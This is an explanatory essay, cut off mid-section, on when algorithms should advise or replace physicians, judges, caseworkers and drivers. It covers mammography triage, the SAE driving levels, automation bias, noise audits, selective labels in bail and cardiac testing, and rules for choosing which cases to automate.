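# When Algorithms Should Support or Replace Physicians, Judges, Caseworkers and Drivers

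## Dividing a decision between an expert and an algorithm

Mistakes by physicians, judges, caseworkers and drivers can deprive people of their health, liberty, income or life. Algorithms can now help make many of these decisions. They are computer programs that turn data about a case into a score, a warning or an action. Somebody has to decide how much of each decision to hand over to them, and there are many options between none and all of it. A hospital can have software advise its radiologists, sort their work, or clear some images with no radiologist involved. A carmaker can sell an automatic brake that acts once in several years, or a car that needs no driver.

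In all these arrangements, the expert is the trained or licensed person, such as a physician or driver, who would make the decision if there were no algorithm. The algorithm often gives the expert a statistical indication, meaning a score, flag or estimate derived from past cases.

### One mammogram, from image to biopsy

Breast cancer screening is a convenient example because every step between the data and the decision is explicit. A screening mammogram is a set of X-ray images, normally two of each breast, taken of a woman without symptoms. Transpara, a commercial program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, searches the images for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions and combines its findings into suspicious regions. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* explains that Transpara scores each region from 1 to 100 and uses the highest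 region score to determine an exam score from 1 to 10.

The exam score is a rank, not a probability of cancer. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scale is calibrated to put roughly a tenth of examinations on each step. A score of 10 therefore places a woman in about the most suspicious tenth. Far fewer than one woman in ten has breast cancer at any screening, so most women who score 10 do not have it.

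An algorithm's score affects a decision only when someone has specified what action follows from it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes how one German screening unit did this. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, without seeing the software's result. If either of them rated it 4 or 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading suspicion, the case went to a consensus meeting of both readers and a programme director. A case also went to the meeting if the software gave the exam a score of 10, which it did whenever any region scored at or above the threshold of 60. At the meeting, the three could see the software's output and decided whether to recall the woman for further imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

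One of the women was 69, and neither radiologist had referred her mammogram to the meeting. The software had marked a mass in her left breast with a region score of 64, which gave the exam a score of 10. Those at the meeting judged the finding to be an architectural distortion, a place where the tissue departs from its normal pattern. After more imaging, a tissue sample confirmed an invasive cancer. If the region score had been five points lower, she would not have been examined again until her next routine screening. Another woman, aged 64, scored just under the cut-off, and her cancer was found only because one of the two radiologists saw it.

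Four terms describe how accurate a test is in such cases. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears. A false positive is a flag on a woman who has no cancer, and a false negative is a cancer that the test fails to flag. *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)*, a National Cancer Institute reference summary for American clinicians, reports that of every 1,000 women screened in the United States, radiologists recall about 100, and about 5 have cancer. If the recalls include all five cancers, about 95 are false positives. Among the 995 women without cancer, that is a false-positive rate of 9.5% and a specificity of 90.5%, yet 19 of every 20 recalled women do not have the disease. At the overall sensitivity the Institute gives, about 79%, the recalls would include only four of the cancers, so slightly more would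 be false positives. The Institute considers even 95% specificity quite low for a screening test, because nearly everyone screened is healthy.

Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but recalls more healthy women, and raising it does the reverse. The right setting depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy or, in a courtroom, how much worse it is to release a defendant who goes on to do harm than to detain one who would not have. Someone has to make that judgment before the algorithm is first used, because it cannot be derived from statistics.

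### Arrangements, from advice to full automation

An algorithm's most limited role is to advise. A judge sees a risk score in the file before sentencing, and a caseworker on the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, sees one before deciding whether to follow up a call. The expert decides every case and may override the algorithm by departing from its recommendation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that the weakness of this arrangement is that the expert decides after seeing the output, and so has to tell good advice from bad each time.

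A second reader avoids this because the expert and the algorithm judge the case without seeing each other's answers. A rule or another person settles any disagreement. Medicine used this arrangement before such software existed. At the screening sites in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and the most experienced radiologist decided when they differed. An algorithm can replace one of the two radiologists or, as in the German unit, join them as a third reader.

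Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish two rules for combining the answers. Under "diagnostic alertness", a flag from either side is enough, while under "diagnostic skepticism" both must agree. An extra reader under the alertness rule can only add flags, so sensitivity cannot fall and specificity cannot rise. Under the skepticism rule, an extra reader can only remove flags, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall. The German unit used the alertness rule to select cases for its consensus meeting, where the people present decided whom to recall.

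Triage means sorting cases by score to decide how much human attention each gets, if any. Linköping University Hospital in Sweden adopted Transpara in 2021. Lyth and colleagues report that two radiologists read only the mammograms with exam scores of 8 to 10, about 30% of the total. One radiologist reads each of the others, so every mammogram still has a human reader.

Under deferral, the algorithm decides some cases and passes the rest to an expert. Lyth and colleagues modelled a version of this, but did not try it in practice, in which the software alone would handle scores up to 7 and one radiologist with the software's help would read scores of 8 to 10. Triage is also a form of deferral if no human reads the cases with the lowest scores. Campagner and colleagues class deferral as delegation because either the expert or the algorithm makes the final judgment in each case. With advice or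 a second reading, there are two judgments to combine.

In emergency intervention, the expert does the whole job and the machine acts only in moments of danger, as automatic emergency braking does. This arrangement would rank last if the order were based on how much of the time the machine works, but it ranks higher here because the machine acts without the expert's approval.

In supervised automation, the machine performs the task continuously while the expert watches and corrects it. Tesla's Autosteer, a form of partial automation, works this way. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to act.

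Under full automation, the algorithm handles every case within its stated limits, and no expert decides or supervises. The robotaxis of the American company Waymo are the current example on the road. In the scheme of Campagner and colleagues, full automation is a limiting case of sharing, because it combines the expert's and the algorithm's judgments by a rule that gives no weight to the expert's.

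Each step up a ladder like this one takes work away from the expert and also changes the work that remains, although the ladder suggests that the rest stays the same. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) warned in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A radiologist who reads mostly suspicious images, or a driver who watches instead of steering, has a different job from before and may be worse at it.

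### The driving levels

Driving has a standard vocabulary for these steps. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by who does which part of the driving. In the table below, the fallback is whoever must take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
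|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must respond to an alert | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
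| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The person behind the wheel of a Level 2 car is still its driver, even if the car steers for an hour without correction. At Level 3, that person may stop watching but must remain able to take back control (a "takeover") when the car issues a "request to intervene". At Level 4, nobody has to respond, because the system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

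SAE reserves the term "full automation" for Level 5, a car that can drive wherever and whenever a human could. In the more general sense, automation is full when no expert decides or supervises inside stated limits, and that begins at Level 4. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) discusses why Level 5 is so hard to reach. In practice, driverless cars operate at Level 4, in set areas and under set conditions, with no human supervising from the driver's seat.

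The levels describe a feature while it is running, and one car may have several features. In an example from SAE International, a person drives to the freeway, becomes a passenger while a Level 4 feature handles the freeway, and drives again after leaving it. Emergency braking has no level because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A person can still advise a vehicle operating at Level 4. In another SAE example, a driverless vehicle stops for an object in its lane, and a remote worker looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed. These boundaries may change, since the International Organization for Standardization lists its version of the document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision.

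### Bias, noise and the misuse of advice

Experts err in two ways that call for different remedies. Bias is error in a consistent direction, on average or against a particular group. Noise is unwanted variation on similar cases, either between experts or in one expert over time. A clinic has a bias if all its radiologists recall too few women with dense breasts, and it has noise if a woman's recall depends on which radiologist was on duty. According to the National Cancer Institute, pathologists vary considerably in diagnosing atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), and a radiologist's rating of the same woman's breast density can change over time. A second human reader helps with noise but does little about a bias that both readers share.

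Adding an algorithm creates new kinds of error. One is automation bias, which means following an algorithm's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into errors of omission, as when a driver fails to brake because the car gave no alarm, and errors of commission, as when someone carries out a system's mistaken instruction. Its plainest example is the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system, which did not use AI. People trusted the system's figures over substantial evidence to the contrary, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. The opposite error is rejecting good algorithmic advice, which many researchers call algorithm aversion. It attracts less outrage, perhaps because people cannot tell whether an expert ignored a correct warning or never received one.

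Both failures bear on complementarity, the state in which the expert and the algorithm together do better than either alone. Write X for the truth of a case, H for the expert's unaided judgment, A for the algorithm's and F for the final decision. Campagner and colleagues then define complementarity, which they also call synergy, by two inequalities that must both hold:

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

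In a hypothetical example, an expert and an algorithm judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right on 75 and both are wrong on 5. They disagree on the other 20, where the algorithm is right 12 times and the expert 8 times. Working alone, the expert would get 83 cases right and the algorithm 87.

Now the expert sees the algorithm's answer, makes the final call, and reconsiders only where the two disagree. Suppose the expert accepts 9 of the 12 good corrections and keeps their own answer in 6 of the 8 cases where the algorithm is wrong. The pair scores 90, which is complementarity. If the expert keeps their own answer in only 2 of those 8 cases, the pair scores 86, which is better than the expert alone but worse than the algorithm alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses "augmentation" for assistance that improves the human's decisions, "impairment" for assistance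 that worsens them, and "complementarity" only when the assisted human outperforms both the unassisted human and the algorithm.

Complementarity requires the expert to accept more good corrections than bad ones, so that the pair beats the expert alone, and to reject more bad advice than good, so that it beats the algorithm alone. Neither skill helps with the 5 cases in the example that both get wrong, so the expert and the algorithm need to make different mistakes, as the radiologists and the software did with the women aged 69 and 64.

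This use of the term goes back at least to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which used accuracy as the measure. Accuracy counts every error equally, so it is poorly suited to decisions about cancer or detention. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) instead requires the pair's loss to be smaller than both the expert's and the algorithm's. A loss can weigh a missed cancer more heavily than a needless recall. It also suits numerical estimates, where the pair may settle on a figure that neither proposed.

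### Accuracy, work and responsibility

People often treat three questions about automation as one: who is more accurate, who does the work, and who is responsible for the result. Answering one does not answer the others. In the invented example, the algorithm was more accurate than the expert, but using both gave the best result. A hospital might give software the easy images because it has too few radiologists, even though they read those images just as well.

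Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, distinguish how much of a task a machine performs from how independently it works. A diagnostic program may only suggest diagnoses, or it may choose one and order the medication. Either version may follow fixed rules, or it may learn from earlier cases and change its behaviour. Simmler and Frischknecht argue that both dimensions affect how far people can control and explain what happens, and so whom the law can reasonably hold to account.

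However, the party that does the work is not always the one responsible for it. SAE International calls its levels "technical rather than legal", and a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, even while neglecting it. Kahn and colleagues note that people in the United States often hold the driver responsible for a crash. *自动驾驶有了统一“准入门槛”* ("Automated driving gets a uniform entry threshold"; People's Daily, 2026) describes how China is writing the division of responsibility into mandatory standards. From January 2027, a standard for Level 2 systems leaves the driver fully responsible for driving, however much of the steering the car does. A standard for Levels 3 and 4 follows in July 2027. It requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, and analysts in China read it as defining what the carmaker is responsible for.

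## Measuring experts' bias and inconsistency before adding an algorithm

Nobody can apply a standard like China's, which compares an automated car with a competent driver, without knowing how well competent drivers drive. A hospital or court considering an algorithm likewise needs to know how often its own experts err, and in which direction, before it can tell whether the algorithm would help.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

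In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician using judgment predicts better from the facts about a person than a formula that weighs those facts the same way every time. The predictions included whether a prisoner would break parole or a patient would recover. Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared the two, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the clinicians, even though many of the formulas were crude.

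Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed a much larger literature in *Science* in 1989 and reached the same conclusion. One of their examples is a rule by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg for telling psychosis from neurosis with a personality questionnaire. The rule adds three of the questionnaire's scores, subtracts two others, and classes the patient as psychotic if the result is 45 or more. It was right about 70% of the time. The 29 clinicians who judged the same questionnaires averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

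A 2000 meta-analysis of 136 such studies by William Grove and colleagues found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl put the clinicians' share even lower, at no more than 5%. The estimates presumably differ because of how large a difference counts as substantial. In many of the remaining studies the two were about equal, so a hospital cannot assume that a formula would beat its own physicians. Meehl thought a tie favoured the formula anyway, because it costs less to use.

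Meehl also raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, as he does most weeks. An observer who knows he has just broken his leg will predict the opposite and be right. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare in the data. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that an expert who spots such a fact can beat the formula. But in a passage that CogSci Summaries quotes, they added, "When operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

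Experts beat a formula only if they reject more bad advice than good, so the objection that they see exceptions the formula misses supports them only if most of those exceptions are real. Identifying real exceptions is hard when the formula is usually right. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

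Experts' observations are still needed. Meehl compared ways of combining facts, and somebody has to notice that a patient is sweating or confused before a formula can use that information.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concludes that differences between such rules and physicians' own diagnoses probably reflect different thresholds for diagnosing disease. A physician who misses fewer sick patients than the rule but wrongly diagnoses more healthy ones may be just as good at telling them apart, but more cautious. A fair comparison therefore holds constant either one kind of error or the total number of positive diagnoses.

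Test conditions also affect how accurate people appear. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that members of the public predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants did not learn after each answer whether it was correct. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment may have made human judgment look better than it is. But its participants were not judges, so it is a poor guide to how accurate judges are.

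### Noise audits and the error formula

Crude formulas can beat trained experts largely because a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while experts' answers vary. An organisation can measure this variation with a noise audit, in which many of its experts independently judge the same cases.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes an audit at an insurance company in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The team wrote realistic, routine cases, such as a financial firm seeking cover against fraud, and about 50 underwriters read each case and set a price. The team measured noise as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices, divided by the average of those prices. If one underwriter asks $80,000 and another $140,000, the noise is $60,000 divided by $110,000, or 55%.

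strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports an audit in which the median variation among a company's claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, was 43%. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%. Judges also vary. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* reports a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

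A noise audit does not require correct answers, so an organisation can run one before it has any data on outcomes. For the same reason, it cannot detect bias. Fifty underwriters could agree perfectly on a premium that is far too low. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* points out that a system can be both noisy and biased, as when judges disagree widely with one another and their sentences for some crimes are also too high on average.

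To measure how much each expert's judgments vary over time, the organisers can include some cases twice, a few weeks apart and with the names changed. They should ask for a risk estimate as well as a decision. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court and still disagree about whether that justifies jail. More consistent predictions would not settle that disagreement. Even a careful audit is limited because written cases leave out what the expert would have noticed in person.

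When the correct answer is available, one formula covers both kinds of error. Let e₁ to eₙ be the estimates that n experts give for the same case, ē their average, and t the true value. Then

(1/n) Σ(eᵢ − t)² = (ē − t)² + (1/n) Σ(eᵢ − ē)²

or, in words, mean squared error = bias² + noise². The equality is exact. Each expert's error is the sum of a personal deviation, eᵢ − ē, and the shared bias, ē − t. Squaring that sum also produces a product of the two, but the products cancel across the experts because their deviations from the average add up to zero.

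Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 20%, and four judges estimate it at 30%, 10%, 40% and 20%. Their average estimate is 25%, so the bias is 5 points and bias² is 25. The estimates differ from that average by 5, −15, 15 and −5 points. The squares of these differences are 25, 225, 225 and 25, and their average, 125, is noise². Bias² and noise² add up to 150, which is also the average of the squares of the judges' four errors (10, −10, 20 and 0).

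Now each judge averages their own estimate with a statistical estimate of 22%. The table shows the result, along with two variations.

| | Estimates (%) | Average | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone | 30, 10, 40, 20 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 150 |
| Each judge averaged with 22 | 26, 16, 31, 21 | 23.5 | 12.25 | 31.25 | 43.5 |
| Each judge averaged with 40 | 35, 25, 40, 30 | 32.5 | 156.25 | 31.25 | 187.5 |
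| Statistical estimate of 22 alone | 22 | 22 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Averaging each judge's estimate with the statistical estimate of 22% cuts the error by 71%. Most of the gain comes from reducing noise, because averaging halves the distance between the judges, which divides noise² by four. But consistency alone is a poor reason to trust an algorithm, because averaging with any fixed number, even a bad one, reduces noise by the same amount. If the statistical estimate were 40%, bias would grow so much that the judges would be less accurate than before.

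The last row shows that the statistical estimate alone would have done better than any of the mixtures, so the mixtures do not show complementarity. Complementarity would require the judges to have information about particular defendants that the algorithm lacks, and a single case cannot show whether they do. How to present a statistical estimate so that experts use it well is a further problem.

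A defendant normally faces one judge, so it also doesn't help that the judges' errors of +10 and −10 cancel out. If the court detained everyone with a risk above 25%, two of these judges would jail the defendant and two would not. Finally, squared error, like accuracy, ignores whether an overestimate does more harm than an underestimate.

### Selective labels

The formula assumes that someone can find out the truth. An auditor can't see a defendant's true risk in any one case, but can estimate it by grouping similar defendants and counting how many miss court. However, only defendants whom judges release can miss court. This is the problem of selective labels, in which outcomes are available only for the cases that experts decided one way.

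Missing outcome data can make a good expert look bad. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 60 whose families have come to court, and 6 of them later fail to appear. An algorithm trained on these outcomes would give all 100 defendants a risk of 10%, and the judge would seem to have jailed 40 low-risk people unnecessarily. Perhaps 12 of those 40 would have failed to appear, a rate of 30%, but the records can't confirm this because all 40 were in jail.

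Researchers can fill in the missing outcomes with estimates, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) warns that every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The best studies of expert error rely on these estimates as little as possible.

### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on past arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. At the time, state law required judges to consider only that risk when deciding on release. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear. This failure rate required no guesses about missing outcomes because it covers only defendants whom judges released.

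To compare the algorithm with judges more generally, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although the court's scheduling gives them similar defendants. Say lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and stricter judges release 80. From the lenient judges' 90, the algorithm selects the 10 with the highest predicted risk for detention. The researchers can then compare failures to appear among the remaining 80 with those among the 80 whom the stricter judges released. All these outcomes are on record because the algorithm never releases anyone whom a judge detained. The algorithm's additional detentions prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' did.

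The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. "Crime", which here mainly means failure to appear in court, would fall by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail would fall by up to 41.9% with the same level of crime. Because the algorithm releases people whom judges had detained, the simulation has to estimate what those people would have done. Its results are therefore less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, although that comparison provides no evidence about defendants whom even lenient judges detain.

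The judges may also have had goals besides preventing missed court dates. A judge may release a high-risk defendant who cares for small children, and that release would be counted as a mistake if measured only by the predicted risk of missing court. Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this by checking other outcomes, and found in simulations that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in detention. They could not check every legitimate reason a judge might have.

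The economist Ashesh Rambachan later tested whether different preferences or private information could explain the New York judges' decisions. He estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other judges may predict well, or the data may not reveal their mistakes. This result is considerably weaker than a finding that judges in general predict badly, but it is harder to attribute to preferences or private information.

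### Testing for heart attack

Emergency physicians face a similar choice when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. The definitive test requires threading an instrument into the heart's arteries, which can damage an artery or the kidneys. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Their algorithm used 16,405 facts about each patient to predict whether a test would lead to bypass surgery or a stent to open the artery.

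Physicians tested 2.9% of patients, and 14.6% of those tested went on to treatment. The tests looked worthwhile on average, at $89,714 per year of life saved. But among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, the cost was about $1.35 million per year of life saved. By a common American standard of $150,000 per year of life, 62% of the tests were not worth doing. Selective labels don't affect this calculation because it includes only patients who were tested.

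Showing that physicians also test too few high-risk patients was harder. They had tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, but that shows only that they disagreed with the algorithm. In the data that Mullainathan and Obermeyer had held back for checking, tests had found 266 patients who needed treatment. Taken literally, the algorithm's predictions implied that testing the untested high-risk patients would find another 2,738, which is implausible. The physicians evidently had information that the algorithm lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the model for a subset of patients, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. Cases like Meehl's broken leg, in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, were common in this emergency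 department, and the physicians were recognizing many of them.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late-diagnosed heart attacks among the untested patients over the next 30 days, rather than estimating the missing test results. Medical guidelines suggest considering a test when the risk of such events exceeds 2%. Among the untested patients whom the algorithm ranked as highest risk, 15.6% had one, although this group made up only 0.15% of the untested. In the top two risk groups together, the rate was 8.26%. Courts have no equivalent evidence, because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date.

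Among high-risk untested patients who did not get an ECG, 4.3% had an adverse event. Their physicians apparently had not suspected a heart attack. A physician who suspects one might leave a patient untested because the patient is too frail for treatment, but will still order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The researchers also used a natural experiment, since some shifts at the hospital tested more patients than others. Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no significant difference to health. Among those at highest risk, it reduced deaths over the following year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. These estimates depend on the shifts having received similar patients and differed only in how much they tested. Patients' predicted risk did differ very slightly between shifts.

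Physicians should have tested some patients they did not, but how many is uncertain. Depending on the assumptions, estimates range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number they currently test. The natural experiment also leaves out patients whom no shift would test. Insurance records from 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients show both too much and too little testing across the United States, but they lack the ECG results and shift times needed to repeat the stronger checks. Only a trial that tested some high-risk patients at random could settle how much undertesting there is.

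The study also suggests that the errors arose partly because physicians used too simple a model of risk. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom they would test, while the best comparable model of the actual risk used 224. Physicians gave roughly appropriate weight to the facts they used, but neglected many others that each matter a little. They also put too much weight on typical symptoms, especially chest pain. With modern methods and far more data, formulas may now beat people at some decisions by being more complex. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had thought the opposite, that people reason in too complicated a way and formulas win by being simpler.

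Telling physicians to be more or less cautious overall cannot correct a bias that leads them to test some patients too much and others too little. A hospital that saw only the wasted tests might pay its physicians to test less. But physicians who test less also test fewer of the high-risk patients, so the policy would increase deaths while saving money.

### Algorithms that reproduce the error

An algorithm can correct experts' bias only if it learns from something better than their decisions. Suppose a developer trains one on the four judges' estimates, with no record of who came to court. At best, it will learn their average, 25%. Its squared error will be 25, far below the judges' 150, because averaging removes the noise. But the bias remains, and it now affects every case in the same way. A noise audit would miss it, because the algorithm's estimates are perfectly consistent.

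Using real outcomes does not always solve the problem, because the recorded outcome may be a poor proxy for the one that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) documented a case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems used a commercial algorithm, which affected millions of people, to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, on the plausible assumption that sicker patients cost more.

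At the same level of illness, the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The algorithm used cost as a measure of health, so it underestimated how sick Black patients were. Judging by signs of uncontrolled illness, they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so deleting race from the data would not have changed its scores.

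The score could predict cost accurately for both groups, so testing it against cost would have missed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' health. Changing what the algorithm predicted, so that it no longer relied on cost alone, reduced the bias by 84%, according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. A hospital can make the same check before it buys such a product, without seeing the code. It needs the scores, the patients' race, and a measure of illness that does not depend on spending on their care.

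## Choosing which cases to automate, with full automation as the limiting case

The emergency physicians correctly judged some patients whom the algorithm misjudged, and vice versa. When an expert and an algorithm are good at different cases, an organisation can choose between them for each kind of case.

### The allocation rule

Suppose that either a machine or an expert decides each case x. Let m(x) be the machine's expected loss, meaning the average harm from its errors in cases like x, and let h(x) be the expert's. Let c be the cost of an expert's review, in the same units. The organisation should automate the case if

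m(x) < h(x) + c

and otherwise give it to an expert. The total loss is a sum with one term per case, so picking the smaller term each time makes the total as small as possible.

Full automation is right when the inequality holds for every kind of case, meaning that an expert's review is never worth its cost. At the other end of the range, where the inequality holds for no kind of case, experts should decide everything. Someone who accepts the rule therefore has no general reason to favour or oppose full automation.

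Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, put the argument in this form. They objected that people who compare a machine's total errors with the experts' total errors are considering only the two ends. In their version, the organisation also decides how much effort to spend on each case it leaves to people. One physician might look at a scan, or three might. If h(x, k) is the experts' loss after k units of effort and B is all the effort available, the organisation minimises

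Σ m(x) over the automated cases + Σ h(x, kₓ) over the rest, with Σ kₓ ≤ B.

Automating the easy cases can then help twice, because it also frees physicians' time for the difficult ones.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 cases of three kinds, and count every error equally.

| Kind of case | Number | Machine's error rate | Experts' error rate | Machine's errors | Experts' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
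| Easy | 700 | 1% | 4% | 7 | 28 |
| Hard | 200 | 10% | 8% | 20 | 16 |
| Unusual | 100 | 30% | 12% | 30 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.7% | 5.6% | 57 | 56 |

On average, the machine and the experts are almost equally good. But if the machine handles the easy cases and the experts handle the rest, only 7 + 16 + 12 = 35 errors remain.

That split needs 300 reviews, assumed so far to cost nothing. Now suppose each review costs as much as 0.05 errors. On a hard case, the expert's expected loss plus the cost of review is 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.13. The machine's expected loss is 0.10, so the machine should take the case. On an unusual case, the expert's total is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17 and the machine's expected loss is 0.30, so the expert should take it.

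| Arrangement | Errors | Reviews | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 57 | 0 | 57 |
| Experts take unusual cases | 39 | 100 | 44 |
| Experts take hard and unusual cases | 35 | 300 | 50 |
| Experts alone | 56 | 1,000 | 106 |

Sending only the unusual cases to experts results in 39 errors, four more than the split with 35, but it saves 200 reviews, which is worth as much as avoiding ten errors.

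If the expert time needed for a review were worth more than avoiding 0.18 errors, even the unusual cases would not be worth sending, and full automation would be best. Having experts review every case would not be best even if their time were free, because the machine does better on the easy ones. An organisation would leave those cases to people only if it counted a machine's error as more than four times as bad as an expert's. Raghu and colleagues allow for giving machine errors more weight, since people may find them harder to notice and correct.

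The result depends heavily on how often the experts err in the smallest group, the unusual cases. If they err in 25% of these cases instead of 12%, their loss plus the cost of review is 0.30 per case, the same as the machine's loss. The total loss from the split is then 7 + 20 + 25 + 5 = 57, which is no better than full automation. The change affects only 13 outcomes in 1,000, so it would barely show up in a trial that reported only overall error rates.

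Someone must also recognise the unusual cases before anyone knows the answer. If the machine identifies only half of them and decides the rest itself, the total is 7 + 20 + 15 + 6 + 2.5 = 50.5, and half the gain is lost. Choosing a figure for c is also partly a value judgment, because a court would have to decide how many wrongful detentions an hour of a judge's time is worth.

### Retinal photographs

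Raghu and colleagues tried the idea on photographs of the retina, which physicians use to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can lead to blindness. The decision was whether a patient needed to see a specialist. Several physicians had graded each photograph independently. A group of physicians had also discussed each one and settled on a grade, which served as the correct answer.

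The physicians erred on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, so a hospital that compared only averages would have given every image to the algorithm. The best split of the images between the physicians and the algorithm lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, because on about 5% of the images the physicians were less likely to err than the algorithm.

Part of the gain came from redeploying the physicians. The total number of gradings stayed the same, so each image they still graded received more opinions than before. A hospital that automated some images to employ fewer physicians would not get that part of the gain.

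Raghu and colleagues sorted the images using two extra networks, one trained to predict the physicians' errors and the other to predict the algorithm's. Sorting by the actual error rates, which nobody knows in practice, worked considerably better. They suggest that better sorting might therefore help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

They could also identify 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors. If its true error rate on such images is zero, no penalty on machine errors, however large, would justify sending them to a physician. But making no errors on a limited set of images does not prove that the true rate is exactly zero. The study also reused existing gradings, unlike later trials of triage in breast screening.

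### Training a model for the cases it keeps

Building the best stand-alone model and then adding a rule for passing some cases to an expert usually doesn't produce the best shared system. Suppose four patients need doses of 10, 10, 10 and 50 units, and a very simple model has to predict the same dose for everyone. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average, 20, which is wrong for all four. If an expert takes over the fourth patient, the model is still wrong by 10 units for each of the others. A model trained on only those three would predict 10 and be right for all three.

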